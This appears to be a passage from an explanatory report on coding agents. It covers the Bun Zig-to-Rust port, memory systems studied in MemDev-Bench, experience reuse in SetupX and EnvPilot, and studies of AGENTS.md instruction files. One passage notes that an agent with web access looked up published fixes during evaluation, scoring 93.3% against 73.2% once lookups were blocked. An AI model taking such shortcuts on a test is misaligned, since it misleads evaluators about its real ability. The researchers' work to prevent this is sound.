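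Nobody ran the port without the tests or without the preparation, so how much each contributed to the success is unknown. The tests seem indispensable, because the agents used them to find what still failed and Sumner used them to decide when to stop. MirrorCode's visible tests probably helped in the same way. The original code mattered too, because it specified nearly everything the new program had to do and so left the agents few requirements to discover. They kept its structure, so they had few conventions to guess. The model may also have known Bun, a public project, from training.

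Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result in a single step. In Zig, this line ran in every version of the program, but the corresponding Rust command runs only in debugging versions, so the released version never added the file. Elsewhere, an agent had left in a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

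Few companies have tests like Bun's for their older systems. Before changing any code, they could have agents write tests that record what the system does now, but the Test Writing results suggest that a person should check those tests too. One easy way is to break the program on purpose in several small ways and see whether the tests fail.

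## Reusing what was learned about a codebase

Suppose an agent spends an hour on tidegauge and learns that readings with flag 4 come from calibration, that all limits belong in the settings file, and that the test suite takes 20 minutes. The next day, the harbour office starts a new session with another request. The harness builds a new prompt that includes nothing from the first session, so the agent has to rediscover all three facts and may miss one.

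A project can avoid this by keeping a file of instructions for agents in its repository, which the harness adds to the prompt in every session. Another option is a memory system, which records what agents do and supplies parts of the record later. A company can also train the model further on the project, as PriCoder does for a private library, but it has to repeat the training as the project changes. The recent tests described here cover the first two options, which don't change the model's weights.

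### How one memory system works

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several memory systems that work with Claude Code, including the open-source Claude-Mem. In its example, the agent had to modify xarray, a Python data-processing library. The task was to add an option for preserving metadata, such as units, to the "where" operation, which keeps or replaces values depending on a condition. The agent's first change broke the existing default, so metadata disappeared whenever a user left the option out, and a test failed. The agent then corrected the default, and all five relevant tests passed.

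Claude-Mem would process this session as follows.

1. After each tool call, Claude Code passes the tool's name, input and result to Claude-Mem.
2. A language model reads the call alongside the user's request. It either skips the call or writes one or more notes, each with a title, some facts, an explanation and a list of the files involved. Here it might write one note about the lost metadata, one about the repair and one about the passing tests. When the agent finishes its response, the model also summarises the work done, the lessons and the next steps.
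3. The system stores the notes and summaries in a database, labelled by project and time. It can also compute embeddings of them for later searches.
4. The next session on the project starts with a short overview of recent work. If the agent wants more, it searches the notes, gets a list of titles and opens the ones that look useful. It can also look at what happened just before and after a given note.

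An agent that later works on metadata elsewhere in xarray could then find the repair together with the failure that led to it.

Notes can go out of date, though. After the first tidegauge session, a note might read "Use NumPy 1.26". This would be good advice until the office moved to Python 3.13, which NumPy 1.26 doesn't support. An agent that trusted the note would then cause the kind of conflict the note was meant to prevent. Other notes are wrong from the start, and an agent can repeat the error in later sessions, as with SQLAgent's stored queries.

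Even a true note can cause mistakes. Chen and colleagues took 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and examined the attempts that failed with memory. A memory had visibly influenced the mistake in 115 of these failures, or about 3% of the roughly 3,400 attempts at these tasks. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after it had already found the right files. In other cases, the old solution relied on assumptions that were false for the new task, or the agent changed more than the task required. Sometimes the agent stuck to the remembered solution despite evidence against it.

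### Memory over real repository histories

MemDev-Bench pairs 555 main tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same repositories. Every earlier task ended before work on its main task began, and reviewers removed any that gave away the main task's solution. Engineers checked how closely each earlier task related to the main one.

To limit the cost, Chen and colleagues tested only the 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through earlier tasks in order while the memory system recorded notes. The researchers then froze the notes, and the agent attempted the main task three times. The earlier tasks were either 3 to 10 related tasks, 7 to 21 related and unrelated tasks, or a longer stretch of 13 to 35 tasks from the repository's development.

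The researchers also had to stop the agent from looking up the published repairs. With unrestricted web access and no memory, it solved 93.3% of the 344 tasks. After they forbade such lookups and blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, it solved 73.2%.

They then selected 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed in at least two of three runs, and 50 of the 211 easier ones. They ran the agent without memory again, so the baseline doesn't come from the runs used to select the tasks. The table gives resolve rates in percent. "Full records" means the prompt contained the uncondensed records of the earlier attempts. The values 39.1, 40.0 and 97.3 are calculated from other published figures.

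| | Hard, related history | Hard, mixed history | Hard, long history | Easier, related history | Easier, mixed history | Easier, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude-Mem | 41.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Average of five memory systems | 39.9 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| Full records | 39.1 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 90.0 |

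On average, the five memory systems added 3.5 to 4.7 points on hard tasks and made almost no difference on easier ones. If the 50 easier tasks are typical of all 211, the average gain over the full set of 344 is only 1 to 2 points. Claude-Mem did best, gaining about 2 to 4.5 points by the same calculation.

Chen and colleagues also separate the tasks that memory rescues from those it spoils. If the agent solves task i in kᵢ of three runs without memory and mᵢ of three runs with it, then over N tasks

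rescue = (1/9N) Σ (3 − kᵢ) · mᵢ

harm = (1/9N) Σ kᵢ · (3 − mᵢ)

Pairing each run without memory with each run with memory gives nine pairs. The rescue rate is the share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeds, and the harm rate is the share in which only the run without memory does. The rescue rate minus the harm rate is the change in the resolve rate. On hard tasks, the five systems averaged a rescue rate of about 11.7% and a harm rate of 7% to 8%. Adding unrelated tasks to a history of related ones hardly changed the rescue rate but raised the harm rate slightly, from 7.1% to 8.0%.

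These figures exaggerate the harm because they also count chance differences between runs. If an agent solves a task half the time, with or without notes, the task adds 25% to both rates on average, even though the notes have no effect. The manual check is probably a better guide to the harm, and it found memory at fault in about 3% of attempts on reliably solved tasks.

To see how memory helps, Chen and colleagues looked at 68 hard tasks that the agent had failed in all three of the new runs without memory. In those runs, it had still edited 74.2% of the files that the human repair changed, and memory rarely raised this share. But with memory the agent usually edited more of the right lines (up to 22.5%, compared with 18.4%), and it passed 23% to 29% of the fail-to-pass tests, compared with 18%. Memory therefore seems to help more with changing the code than with finding the right file.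 Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in the same runs they used as the baseline.

Memory systems hardly changed the amount of work per task. On hard tasks, the agent took 185 steps on average without memory and between 166 and 190 with a memory system. Full records reduced this to between 113 and 142 steps, perhaps because they preserve failed attempts and test results that short notes leave out. But full records used 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million for the memory systems. These figures exclude the work of building the memory. For Claude-Mem, a model must consider every tool call in every earlier session.

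In a broader trial, the researchers ran 29 other memory systems once each on 150 of the tasks. The systems scored between 46.0% and 52.7%, and 22 of them beat the 47.8% scored by the agent without memory. A baseline built on ordinary text search reached 50.0%, so more elaborate designs don't necessarily do better.

These experiments used one model and 12 well-known Python projects that it had very likely trained on. Memory could help more with private code, where the model starts out knowing less, but MemDev-Bench can't show this.

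### Experience from other projects

Notes about xarray may make an agent better at working on xarray, but they help it adapt to unfamiliar software only if some of the lessons carry over to other projects. Two systems for installing projects test this, because the researchers kept the test projects out of the systems' memory.

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SETUPX*, built SetupX, which turns the records of past installations into a collection of problems and fixes. One record is about Poetry, a tool that installs Python packages from a list of exact versions. It contains:

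- typical error messages, such as "version solving failed"
- advice to resolve the conflict inside Poetry and not to install packages by hand, which could bring in other versions
- the commands to run
- a count of how often the record has come up (63 times), helped (37) and failed (15)

When an installation fails, SetupX ranks records by

similarity × (1 + successes / uses) × b

where b is 1.5 for a record that has worked at least 20% of the time over five or more uses, 0.6 for one that has worked less than 10% of the time, and 1 otherwise. The Poetry record's similarity therefore counts about 2.4 times. This gives the system some protection against stale advice, since a fix that stops working gradually falls in the ranking. A language model then picks three of the ten highest-ranked records. Before trying a fix, SetupX saves a copy of the container so that it can go back if the fix fails.

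Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX on 100 Python repositories from EnvBench, after removing every record that came from those repositories from its stored experience. With Qwen3.5-plus as the model, SetupX set up 82 of them without stored experience and 92 with it. The benefit depended on choosing the right records. When the language model did not select the records, SetupX set up 86. When the researchers also added misleading records, it set up 81, one fewer than with no records.

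The gain of ten repositories is uncertain because each version ran only once. One agent looked for faults in each finished setup and another checked the faults it reported, but both were part of SetupX and used the same model. Claude Code's harness, also using that model, set up 73 repositories in this test, 19 points behind SetupX. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, SetupX finished 19 points behind Claude Code. The two studies used different repositories, models and criteria for success, so a ranking of setup agents from one study may not hold in another.

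*EnvPilot* tests the same idea in nine programming languages. Its memory contains 667 records, each with a problem, an explanation and a command. In one record, Rust's build tool fails because a shared library is missing, and the command installs the package that contains it. EnvPilot searches this memory without waiting for an error. A language model first reads the project's documentation and configuration, then writes questions about what is likely to go wrong, such as whether two required versions are compatible. The system searches with each question and gives the agent the ten highest-ranked records overall.

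The test set has 112 tasks from popular public repositories. None of the records came from these repositories. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from 2025, EnvPilot succeeded on 62.5% of the tasks without its memory and 75.0% with it. A setup counted as successful if the project's tests ran to the end, whether or not they passed. The average cost per task was 6.3 cents, compared with 5.8 cents for SWE-agent, the harness EnvPilot is built on.

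Go projects account for much of the improvement, with successes rising from 5 to 11 out of 13. In C and C++, successes fell from 17 to 15 out of 25. The drop could easily be chance, but the researchers suggest that agents are more likely to misapply old fixes in those languages because build tools vary so much between projects.

Success peaked at 75.0% with ten records and fell to 71.4% with twenty, perhaps because irrelevant records distracted the agent. Since the researchers compared these settings on the same 112 tasks, the gain with ten records may be slightly inflated. When the records lacked either the command or the explanation, success was only 67.0%. The agent seems to have benefited from both, unlike in the experiments with esoteric languages, where helper code worked but advice alone did not.

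Experience from one project can therefore help an agent install another. The knowledge that carries over is about tools that thousands of projects use, such as Poetry or Rust's build tool. Neither test shows that experience of one company's billing system would help an agent understand another's.

### Instruction files and the need for human setup

Instruction files are usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They typically describe the project's layout, the commands for building and testing it, and its conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. A developer can write the file or have an agent generate it, and many harnesses have a built-in command to generate one.

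Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested both developer-written and agent-generated files. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added such files, averaging 641 words. Four models attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. The models also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks, but only with a generated file and with none, because those repositories had no developer-written files.

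Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by almost 20%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to find them because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

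A smaller study with newer models also found no clear benefit. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 17, running each task three times with and without the context file, in three Python projects whose developers had supplied one. Sonnet solved 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a 10-point effect, and Khatri estimates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

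Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found programming mistakes that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented. In one attempt, the agent had learned from the code which rule it had to enforce, but it connected the check wrongly.

The files may still save time. In one of the three projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Sonnet ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes, though these figures come from only a handful of tasks. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a similar saving on a different set of tasks, where mean completion time fell from 163 to 130 seconds and output tokens fell by 20%. But Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs, and Khatri found no change for GPT-5.5, so the effect on effort probably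 depends on the project and the file.

On the tasks tested, agents without a guide to the project did about as well as agents with one. SetupX also installed most projects with no stored experience, and the experience that improved its results came from earlier agent runs rather than a manual. These results suggest that agents don't need one form of human setup, a written guide, before they can work in a new codebase.

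But the agents in the instruction-file tests had other help. The researchers had already built the environments, so installation instructions were unlikely to matter. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite vague issues as detailed specifications. All the repositories were public Python projects, where a model can guess a lot from general knowledge. Hidden tests don't usually check conventions, so a file that helped the agent follow the project's style would not have raised its score.

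Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the repository doesn't already explain. For tidegauge, such a file could be two lines long. The first would state whether estimated readings count towards the official maximum, which the agent can't learn from the data. The second would warn the agent never to test alerts with the real address list. The agent can find the layout, package versions and settings file by itself.
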